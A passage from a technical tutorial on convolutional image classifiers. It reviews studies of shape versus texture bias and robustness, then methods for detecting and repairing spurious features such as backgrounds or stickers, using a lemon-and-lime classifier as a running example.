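| ViT (transformer) | 86.6 million | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on pictures with text) | 86.6 million | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

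The standard ResNet50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weak, but almost three quarters when local shape was disrupted. People also found the 6×6 shuffle hardest, but they did far better on it than the network. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no built-in preference for texture and depend mainly on local shape.

The two ResNet50s have the same design, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. The modern training included pictures with patches cut out or pasted in from other pictures. These resemble shuffled pictures, which may partly explain why the second network did better.

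MobileNetV3 is the only small network in the table, and it lost the most accuracy in every column. It still has about 160 times as many weights as the 33,834-weight network described earlier. EfficientNet has small versions too, but B5 is a large one. It was trained on 456×456 images and tested here on 224×224 images, so its results may partly reflect the change in image size.

The choice of pictures may have inflated some networks' results. The team mostly picked photographs that a pretrained ResNet50 had classified with the highest confidence. The 16 classes were also broad. A network needs less texture to recognise a dog than to identify its breed, and smoothing reduced performance more on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

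### Why the order of the cues can change

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed cues by different methods and got nearly the opposite result for an older CNN, ResNet101. To remove texture, they repeatedly spread colour along edges but not across them, until surfaces became almost uniform. To remove shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet101 correctly classified 98.9% of the original pictures, 84.8% of those with shape removed and 32.6% of those with texture removed.

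How strongly each study removed texture probably explains much of the difference. The smoothing that Burgert and colleagues used left about half of the fine detail, whereas Heinert and colleagues repeated their process more than 16,000 times. The results for shape are harder to reconcile. Heinert and colleagues' irregular cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel patches in Burgert and colleagues' 6×6 grid, yet ResNet101 kept 86% of its accuracy with the cells, while the standard ResNet50 kept 28% with the grid. The networks, pictures and scoring all differed. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if its probability was above 0.5. Taking the most probable class instead raises the 28% to only 36%.

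Figures such as 80% and 28% therefore measure how a network responds to one alteration at one strength. They are useful for comparing networks tested in the same way, but they do not show that local shape matters more to CNNs than texture does.

### Measuring each cue by rank

The conflict test's score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network uses either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures. Its shape bias is 0.8, the same as that of a network that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures.

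Kim and colleagues also object to the usual scoring method, which ignores guesses outside the test's classes. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but rabbits are not among the 16 classes, this method counts the answer as "cat".

Many of the pictures in the conflict test were unclear. When 22 people tried to name both the shape and the texture in pictures from the test, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

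The team therefore made separate pictures for the two cues. For ten classes with a distinctive form, such as hourglasses, they drew the object's contours in white on black. For ten classes with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs, they cut pieces from inside the object and rearranged them. The set has 300 pictures per class, or 6,000 in total. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

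For each cue, the measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct class:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of pictures, and rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for picture i. If the correct class comes first for one picture, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. A near miss thus earns partial credit. The team calculates preference from the two sensitivities:

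texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The reported texture preference for a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. (The sensitivities in the paper's appendix give 0.50.) By this measure, the network has no preference for either cue.

The sensitivities can also reveal changes that the older score misses:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias, older test |
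|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Modern training made ResNet-50 better at recognising both cues but hardly changed its shape bias on the older test. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes to the training pictures that are designed to mislead it. A strong version raised the shape bias to 0.74, but the network became worse at recognising objects from their contours, so a high shape bias is not evidence that a network is good at using shape.

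The new measure also has a weakness, because its result could change with the choice of classes. The shape pictures and the texture pictures show different classes, each chosen because the relevant cue identifies it well. A preference of 0.5 means that the network classified the two sets about equally well. When the team repeated part of the analysis with less distinctive classes, most of the expected effects of different training methods were no longer statistically significant.

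### What remains of the dispute

Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' suppression method for not fully accounting for fine texture and for still relying on ratios. They compared it with their own method on networks whose training should have increased their reliance on shape. The suppression method showed a shift towards texture in networks trained on pictures with deliberately misleading textures, and no shift towards shape in the others.

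The objection about fine texture is fair, because the smoothing leaves a lot of detail. The objection about ratios is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues compare each altered score with the network's original score and report each cue separately. A network that makes little use of either cue therefore looks different from one that relies heavily on both. The comparison by Kim and colleagues required combining the results into a single preference, which Burgert and colleagues did not do.

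Geirhos et al. and Burgert et al. disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. A contour on one of many bottles counts as texture for Geirhos et al. and as local shape for Burgert et al. Both results are consistent with a standard CNN relying heavily on details much smaller than the object.

All three teams agree that training can change which cues a network uses, even when its design stays the same. Changing the training of ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, the accuracy it kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, and its shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83. All three teams also found that people recognise shapes better than standard CNNs do. In Kim and colleagues' study, people identified 99% of the contour drawings correctly, while ImageNet CNNs' first guesses were right 46% of the time on average. That comparison favours the people, because they chose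 from a short list of classes and the networks chose from 1,000.

None of these experiments used 32×32 pictures. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues compared, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94). The 9-pixel BagNet's receptive field covers 4% of the width of a 224×224 picture, while that of the small network described earlier covers 69% of the width of a 32×32 one. Findings about texture in ImageNet networks are therefore a poor guide to what a small network does, and it is better to test the small network itself.

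### Whether relying on shape makes a classifier better

Noise, rain and snow disturb fine patterns more than outlines, so a network that uses shape should classify such images more accurately. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. The corruption error summarises how badly a network does on these pictures, so lower is better.

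| ResNet-50 trained on | Corruption error | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.7 | 76.1% |
| Restyled pictures | 77.3 | 60.2% |
| Both | 69.3 | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures | 73.8 | 76.7% |

Training on both ordinary and restyled pictures lowered the corruption error considerably. But the network trained on restyled pictures alone, which had the 81% shape bias, had a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary network. It did better on noise but much worse on two of the four kinds of blur. Its low accuracy on undamaged pictures also raises its corruption error, so we can't tell from this comparison whether relying on shape helps.

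Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape from the effect of restyling. They trained ResNet18s on 20 ImageNet classes. For some of the networks, they replaced the photographs in the first stage of training with edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from the photographs, with contours but no texture. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them. The middle column shows the number of shape answers to 100 pictures from the conflict test.

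| First stage of training | Shape answers | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but did not improve accuracy on damaged pictures. The blended pictures gave the best accuracy with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes a network more robust, and that the increased use of shape is a by-product. This is the most convincing evidence on the question because they varied shape and restyling independently.

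Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell as shape bias rose. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias was moderately correlated with better results on sketches, cartoons and paintings, but had no clear relation to performance on damaged pictures. Adversarially trained networks did best on sketches and similar pictures when their shape bias was around 0.5.

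But these results rely on the older test. Kim and colleagues used their own measure and found that the more accurate ResNet-50s were more sensitive to both shape and texture. Heinert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about damaged pictures. For each of 43 classifiers, they averaged its accuracy on pictures without texture and pictures without shape, then divided by its accuracy on the originals. This score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on damaged pictures, compared with 0.79 for the older shape bias.

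Recognising an hourglass from its contours is a classification task, so a network that is better at classification in general will probably be more sensitive to both cues. The correlations therefore do not show that a classifier would improve if it used either cue better.

For a small project, having cues that stay reliable where the classifier has to work matters more than having a high shape bias. Relying more on shape would make the fruit classifier worse, because lemons and limes have the same outline. Coloured shop lights can make colour unreliable, however, and leaves can hide half of a fruit's outline.

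### A procedure for one's own classifier

The suppression method suits a small project best because it works with any classes and needs no style transfer. The ranking-based measure is less suitable when there are few classes. With 1,000 classes, random rankings give a sensitivity of less than 0.01, but with three they give (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61, which leaves little difference between the scores for random and perfect rankings.

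The procedure starts with altered copies of the test set. If the results will guide changes to the classifier, validation pictures should take its place so that the test set stays unused. For 32×32 pictures, these copies are a reasonable start:

| Copy | Cue weakened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Colour | Same brightness value in all three channels |
| Blurred | Texture | Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 pixel |
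| Shuffled 2×2 | Global shape | Patches of 16×16 pixels |
| Shuffled 4×4 | Global and local shape | Patches of 8×8 pixels |
| Lines only | None | The edges between the shuffled patches, drawn on the intact picture |

Settings published for 224×224 pictures do not carry over to 32×32 ones. One of the alterations Burgert and colleagues used was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. At 32×32 that scales to 0.29 pixels, which changes almost nothing because shrinking the picture has already removed most of the texture. A standard deviation of 1 pixel starts to erase small parts such as the knob of a lemon, so it is worth trying several strengths and looking at the results. The 2×2 shuffle should skip the one arrangement in 24 that leaves every patch in place.

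The next step is to rescale each accuracy with the relative-accuracy formula given earlier, so that chance becomes 0 and the original score becomes 1. Suppose the fruit classifier gets these results on equal numbers of lemons, limes and bananas:

| Copy | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 1.00 |
| Greyscale | 58% | 0.39 |
| Blurred | 93% | 0.95 |
| Shuffled 2×2 | 88% | 0.87 |
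| Shuffled 4×4 | 71% | 0.60 |
| Lines only, 4×4 | 86% | 0.84 |

If the classes are unequal in size, the program should calculate the accuracy for each class and average the results, because otherwise chance accuracy is not one third.

Colour is the most important cue here. Outline alone would allow 67% accuracy, the ceiling calculated earlier. The network scored only 58% on the greyscale pictures, so it must have misclassified some bananas or done worse than chance on lemons and limes. A table of its predictions for each fruit would show which happened. If it labels many greyscale bananas as lemons, either it had been using colour to recognise bananas as well, or greyscale pictures cause errors for some other reason.

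The 4×4 shuffle lowers relative accuracy by 0.40, but the lines alone account for 0.16 of that. Local shape therefore matters, but less than the full drop implies. With 300 test pictures, these relative accuracies have standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.05, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.87 could be partly due to chance. Repeating the measurement on networks trained with different seeds would show whether they all rely on the same cues.

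Altered pictures can lower a network's accuracy merely because it has never seen anything like them, and the size of this effect varies between networks. When Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an 8×8 grid on intact pictures, the accuracy of the ResNet50 with modern training fell to 0.55, and it fell to 0.34 when they shuffled the grid's squares. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35, so the lines alone had little effect.

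Tests on blurred pictures can mislead in the same way. Mummadi and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ordinary photographs, and it classified 43% of blurred pictures correctly. They then retrained it on blurred pictures, adjusting only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps and leaving every filter unchanged. Accuracy rose to 77%, so the filters had already been picking up enough information to reach that accuracy, but the later layers had not been using it properly.

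Retraining can separate these explanations in a small project too. Suppose a copy of the fruit classifier is trained on greyscale pictures from the start. If it reaches 90% accuracy, brightness and shape are enough for the task, and the original network relied on colour without needing to. If it stays near 67%, the task probably needs colour.

A small drop in accuracy can also have more than one explanation. Bananas differ from lemons in both outline and texture, so a network that uses both cues may stay just as accurate when one of them is removed. Weakening both cues together tests for this. If blur and shuffling each reduce accuracy only a little but together reduce it a lot, the network was using each cue as a substitute for the other.

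The small network described earlier has a linear layer with a separate weight for every position, so moving a patch changes which weights apply to it. Shuffling could therefore lower accuracy even if the network used only the patches' colour. Shifting intact pictures by 8 pixels, with the fruit still fully in the frame, measures the effect of position alone. If the shift lowers accuracy as much as the 4×4 shuffle does, the shuffle result is not evidence that the network relies on shape.

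## Testing a trained classifier for spurious features

Suppressing colour can't show whether a classifier uses the colour of the fruit or of the table. A high test score can't show this either, because test pictures often contain the same spurious features as the training pictures (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*).

### Accuracy in each group

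Suppose 1,000 test pictures have the same mix of tables as the training pictures described earlier, with 475 lemons on wood, 475 limes on white and 25 of each fruit on the other table. A network that is right 99% of the time in the two large groups and 60% of the time in the two small ones has an overall accuracy of

(950 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 97%

The overall score would be the same if the network were right 97% of the time in every group:

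| Network | Large groups | Small groups | Overall | New pictures, random tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies partly on the table | 99% | 60% | 97% | 79.5% |
| Equally good on both tables | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Relies only on the table | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the classifier does worst. It is 60%, 97% and 0% for these three networks, a clear difference that the overall score does not show.

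The groups that matter most are usually the smallest, so their accuracies are uncertain. If a network gets n pictures and is right on a share p of them, a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the network classifies 14 out of 20 images correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 48% to 85%, so it might be close to guessing or nearly as accurate as it is on the large groups. For 140 correct out of 200, the interval is 63% to 76%.

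Taking the lowest of several uncertain results also makes the network look worse than it is. If four groups of 20 pictures each had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest of the four measured accuracies would average about 60%. Choosing between networks by their worst-group accuracy on such small groups therefore depends partly on chance, and Delzer and Bender found it unreliable in their experiments. Photographing another hundred limes on wood helps more than any statistical correction.

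### Waterbirds

The standard benchmark for worst-group accuracy is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

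In the validation and test sets, half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are on each background, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

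They trained a ResNet50, already pretrained on ImageNet, in the ordinary way with three different settings:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Much stronger penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One epoch only | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The average accuracies differ by 3.5 points and the worst-group accuracies by 53. With the usual settings, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem did not show in the training accuracy either.

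Results also vary between studies. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 98.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.7% for ordinary training. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially, so a classifier trained on a small dataset may do badly on some groups even when its average is high.

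Testing a classifier for spurious features is easier on Waterbirds than on most real collections, because its makers knew the spurious feature and could produce as many rare combinations as they needed. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to label the feature in every test picture. If pictures of fruit are grouped by the table in the background, the result doesn't show whether the classifier relies on a sticker on the fruit.

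### Pictures from a new source

The strongest test is to run the classifier on new images in which class and setting are no longer correlated as they were in the training images. This directly measures how often the classifier fails when the correlation is gone, and it can reveal a problem nobody suspected.

A fall in accuracy may also mean that the new pictures are harder, for example because the light is poor. If accuracy falls by about the same amount for lemons and limes on both tables, the pictures are probably harder. If it falls only for lemons on white and limes on wood, the table is the likely cause.

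A clearer test is to photograph each new fruit on both tables in the same light. If the network recognises 97 of 100 limes on the white table but only 65 of the same limes on the wooden one, differences between the limes can't explain the gap.

This test costs the most work and, like splitting the data by source, misses any spurious feature that the old and new pictures share.

### Swapping backgrounds

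When new photographs are not available, a program can cut out the objects and paste them onto other backgrounds. Testing the trained network on these images shows whether it uses the background to predict the class, whereas the blanked-object check described earlier shows only whether it could.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by pasting objects from ImageNet pictures onto new backgrounds. The pictures were grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Pasting leaves visible edges and other flaws, which can lower accuracy whatever the background shows, so the paper compared two sets of pasted pictures. In one set, each object's background came from another picture of its own class, and in the other, it came from a picture of a random class. Because both sets have the same flaws, the difference in accuracy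 between them measures the effect of the background's class.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original pictures, but the second depends more than twice as much on the background. The first network also shows why the control is necessary. Its accuracy fell by 20 points between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds, but it had already lost 14 of those points when the background came from the right class.

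Across all the networks, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. Xiao and colleagues considered the number of classes and the amount of data as possible reasons for the larger difference, but found no evidence for either.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error. The most misleading insect background made the network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

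The result depends on which new backgrounds are used. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes, ranging from closely related to the object's own class to unrelated. For 35 networks, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of people than natural ones, had the opposite effect. When the object was removed and the gap filled in, six representative networks still named the right class for 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

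Swapping backgrounds requires an outline of each object, drawn by hand or found by a program. It tests everything around the object at once, so nobody has to guess which part of the background matters. It misses spurious features on the object itself, and any shadow or coloured reflection that the program includes in the outline.

### Adding or removing one feature

If someone already suspects a particular feature, the most precise test is to change that feature and nothing else. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They take pictures that lack the feature and that the network does not assign to the feature's class, add the feature, and count how many the network now assigns to that class:

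spurious score = pictures that switch to the feature's class / pictures tested

They treat a score above 0.85 as clear reliance and one below 0.1 as none.

Suppose all the bananas in the fruit collection had a shop sticker. Pasting the sticker onto 100 lemons and limes that the network had not called bananas might make it call 40 of them bananas, for a score of 0.40. A plain grey patch of the same size in the same place is a useful control. If the network calls 15 of them bananas with the patch, part of the sticker's effect comes from covering the fruit.

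*S²COPE* (2026) describes a similar test on photographs of skin. In the collection it used, coloured patches for calibrating the camera tend to appear next to harmless growths. Inserting such a patch into pictures of malignant growths that a classifier had identified correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them.

Adding a feature to an image shows whether it can change the network's answer, while removing it shows whether the network depends on it. The results can differ because a network that recognises bananas from either the sticker or the outline will still recognise them without the sticker, but may classify a lemon with a sticker as a banana. Both tests are worth running, but they only cover features that someone has already thought of.

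### Heat maps

A heat map marks the pixels that most affected the network's prediction. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how much the score of the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM instead uses the feature maps of a late convolution layer. It weights each map by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part. In the small network described earlier, the last convolution produces 8×8 maps, so Grad-CAM could locate a sticker only to within a few pixels.

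Heat maps can work well when someone knows what to look for. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to recognise cars from pictures with a 5×5-pixel white marker in the top left corner. On test pictures with the marker, the strongest point was on the marker in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without it, the strongest point was in the same corner in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The network also uses the empty corner, because a missing marker suggests that the picture does not show a car. But a person who did not know about the marker would see only a bright spot on an empty corner and might blame the method. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that people may judge a correct map to be bad because it shows a shortcut they did not expect.

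Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when nobody knows the feature. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in one class. They then measured how similar the heat maps were to each other and to an ideal map that marked only the planted feature. They read a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges for four kinds of heat map with the tag:

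| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag, tag present: map against ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Network ignores the tag, tag present: map against ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| No tag present: map of one network against map of the other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

On the dog pictures, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network did not use it as when it did. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods revealed it reliably.

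Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that maps of pictures without the tag give no useful warning. This does not follow from the numbers alone, since three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the team's own standard. The maps of the two networks did differ, but a person might not be able to tell what the difference meant.

Their experiment with 200 people is better evidence on that point. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a planted feature, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants had been warned about such features. The maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV,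 which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept chosen in advance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measure was at fault. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, almost as high as the 1.000 scored by perfect maps. They proposed testing instead whether a classifier could tell from a single heat map if the network that produced it relied on a planted feature. For each of three planted features, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier on their heat maps. On maps from new networks, it was right 72% to 83% of the time for one set of simple drawn shapes and 99% to 100% for another. On the second set, it succeeded even with pictures that had no planted feature and came from unaffected classes.

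So heat maps can contain the information, but people often can't see it. This does not make heat maps a practical test for unsuspected features, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks that had the feature it was meant to detect.

Heat maps also show where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. If a spot on a lemon is bright, the network could be responding to the lemon's colour, its pitting or a sticker. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that heat maps can miss a dependence on geometric changes. For a small project, they are an easy way to find possible spurious features, which the addition test can then check.

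### Searching for features nobody suspected

One way to search for spurious features is to group pictures with similar heat maps, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue bands beside aeroplanes. Delzer and Bender found that this method worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that the method assumes the feature is in a similar place in every picture, which is true of a tag in one corner but not of a sticker that moves around with the banana.

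Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes by looking at the network's last layer instead. Their method splits the score of a class into separate contributions:

score of class k = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

Each α measures one way in which the training pictures of that class differ from each other. For hummingbirds, one of them measures how much of a bird feeder the picture contains. The method then has three steps:

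1. For each of the 128 contributions that vary most, a program starts from a plain grey picture and changes it to make that contribution as large as possible.
2. The program keeps the ten resulting pictures that the network most confidently assigns to the class.
3. A person looks at each one, along with the five training pictures where the contribution is largest and their heat maps, and marks it as spurious if they consistently show something other than the class.

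This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. One was the feeder for hummingbirds, which was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Others were graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the features with real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, even when a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting on the feeder. The team collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They then used the AUC to measure how reliably networks scored pictures of the actual class object higher than these photographs. A ConvNeXt-L network with 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet had an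 average AUC of 0.803, and a version pretrained on a larger collection had 0.910. The team had chosen photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, so these values do not measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

The method needs an adversarially trained network, because with an ordinary one the first step would produce pictures that look like noise. It also needs a person to recognise the feature, so it would probably miss JPEG traces. By design, it keeps only features that can make the network predict the class when the object is absent. A person would need a few minutes to do their part for three fruits, but the method has not been shown to work on 32×32 pictures.

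Some newer methods need less information. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches inside a vision transformer without human labels, and its examples again include hummingbirds and freight cars. *UNBOX* (2026) works without the training pictures or access to the network's internals. It found, for example, that a classifier associated the label "baseball player" largely with general signs of outdoor sport.

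### Tracing an answer back to the training pictures

A heat map of a test picture can't mark a feature that is missing from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, mark regions of the training pictures instead. For a given test picture, their program calculates the direction in which the weights would have to move to reduce the loss, and does the same for each training picture. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures the training picture's influence:

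influence = cos(direction for training picture, direction for test picture)

A value near 1 means that training on that picture helps with the test picture, and a negative value means it hurts. The program then calculates how much changing each pixel of the training picture would change this influence, which gives a heat map of that picture.

Bacha and George put a red square on the training pictures of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then mistook a sheep without the square for a cow. Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause. The most influential training picture showed a sheep with the square, and its map marked the square. Grad-CAM did much better at finding the missing marker in the textbook exercise, but that result is based on many pictures, while this is a single example.

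Their planted-patch test on CIFAR-10 was more systematic. They used only the dog, ship and automobile pictures, and put a coloured square in the lower right corner of a share of the dog training pictures. They trained a small CNN from scratch for each of 17 shares between 0% and 100%, then tested each CNN on dogs without the square and ships with it.

As the share of training dogs with the square rose, accuracy fell on both ships with the square and dogs without it. The network soon began to mistake ships with the square for dogs, because it had never seen the square on a ship in training. It continued to recognise dogs without the square until almost all the training dogs had one. For each share, Bacha and George took five ships with the square and the ten most harmful training pictures for each ship. As the network relied more on the square, a larger proportion of the most strongly marked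 pixels lay inside it.

The test shows that the method can locate a feature in a small CNN, but not that it would have found an unknown one, because the team had added the square to the ship pictures. The method needs the original training pictures and, for each picture, one number per weight. The lemon and lime network has 25,634 weights, so 1,000 training pictures require about 26 million numbers, which is easy to handle. The method would probably miss features that are spread over the whole picture, such as blur or a difference in brightness.

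A sensible test starts with a few new pictures that the classifier got wrong. If the training pictures that contributed most to misclassifying a lemon repeatedly show the same sticker, the next step is to paste that sticker onto pictures of other lemons and count how many of the classifier's answers change.

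## Repairing a classifier that relies on a spurious feature

If tests show that the fruit classifier relies on the table or on a sticker, the right repair depends on what its builder knows about the feature and can still change. The builder can break the link between the feature and the class by adding new pictures or changing the existing ones. If neither is possible, the builder can only change how the network trains.

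### Adding the missing combinations

The lemon and lime collection described earlier had 475 pictures of each fruit on its usual table and 25 on the other. Adding 450 pictures of lemons on white and 450 of limes on wood would make all four groups equal. A network that answered by the table alone would then get 950 of the 1,900 pictures right, no better than guessing.

The two-number model from earlier, where a is the table's contribution to the margin and b is the fruit's, shows how this affects training. When training starts, every picture has a weight of 0.5, so the pull on a is 950 × 0.5 − 950 × 0.5 = 0. The pull stays at zero as b grows, because all four groups keep the same margin.

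More training on the balanced pictures can also repair a network that already relies on the table. If a = 2.94 and b = 0, pictures on the usual table have a weight of 0.05 and the others a weight of 0.95:

table: 950 × 0.05 − 950 × 0.95 = −855

fruit: 950 × 0.05 + 950 × 0.95 = 950

The table's contribution shrinks while the fruit's grows.

If someone takes all 900 new pictures in one later session, with different light, a network could learn that wood means lemon in the old light and lime in the new. That rule classifies 1,850 of the 1,900 pictures correctly without using the fruit. It is harder to learn than a rule about one feature. Photographing all four combinations in the new session prevents the problem.

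Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect of the missing combinations on Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto water or land. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on four versions of the data and tested each network on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey ones:

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
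|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over the usual 95% mix. Increasing the share of exceptions from zero to 5% added 35 points, so even a builder who can't photograph 900 more fruits would benefit from photographing some.

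### Masking or replacing the background

If a program can locate the object, it can paint the background grey. In the table above, this raised the worst-group accuracy of the network trained on the 95% mix from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. But a network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 75.2% on ordinary ones. The background therefore also has to be painted grey when the classifier is in use, so the program must find the object's outline in every new picture.

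A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds can take ordinary pictures once it is finished. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used this method on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%. Exact outlines were available for these birds, and poor cut-outs could give worse results.

Cropping needs only the object's rough position. It leaves some background in the corners but reduces the table's share of the picture. The crop should be square, because stretching a tight rectangular crop into a square would distort a banana's outline. None of these methods removes a sticker on the fruit itself.

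### Filtering out a colour or a fine pattern

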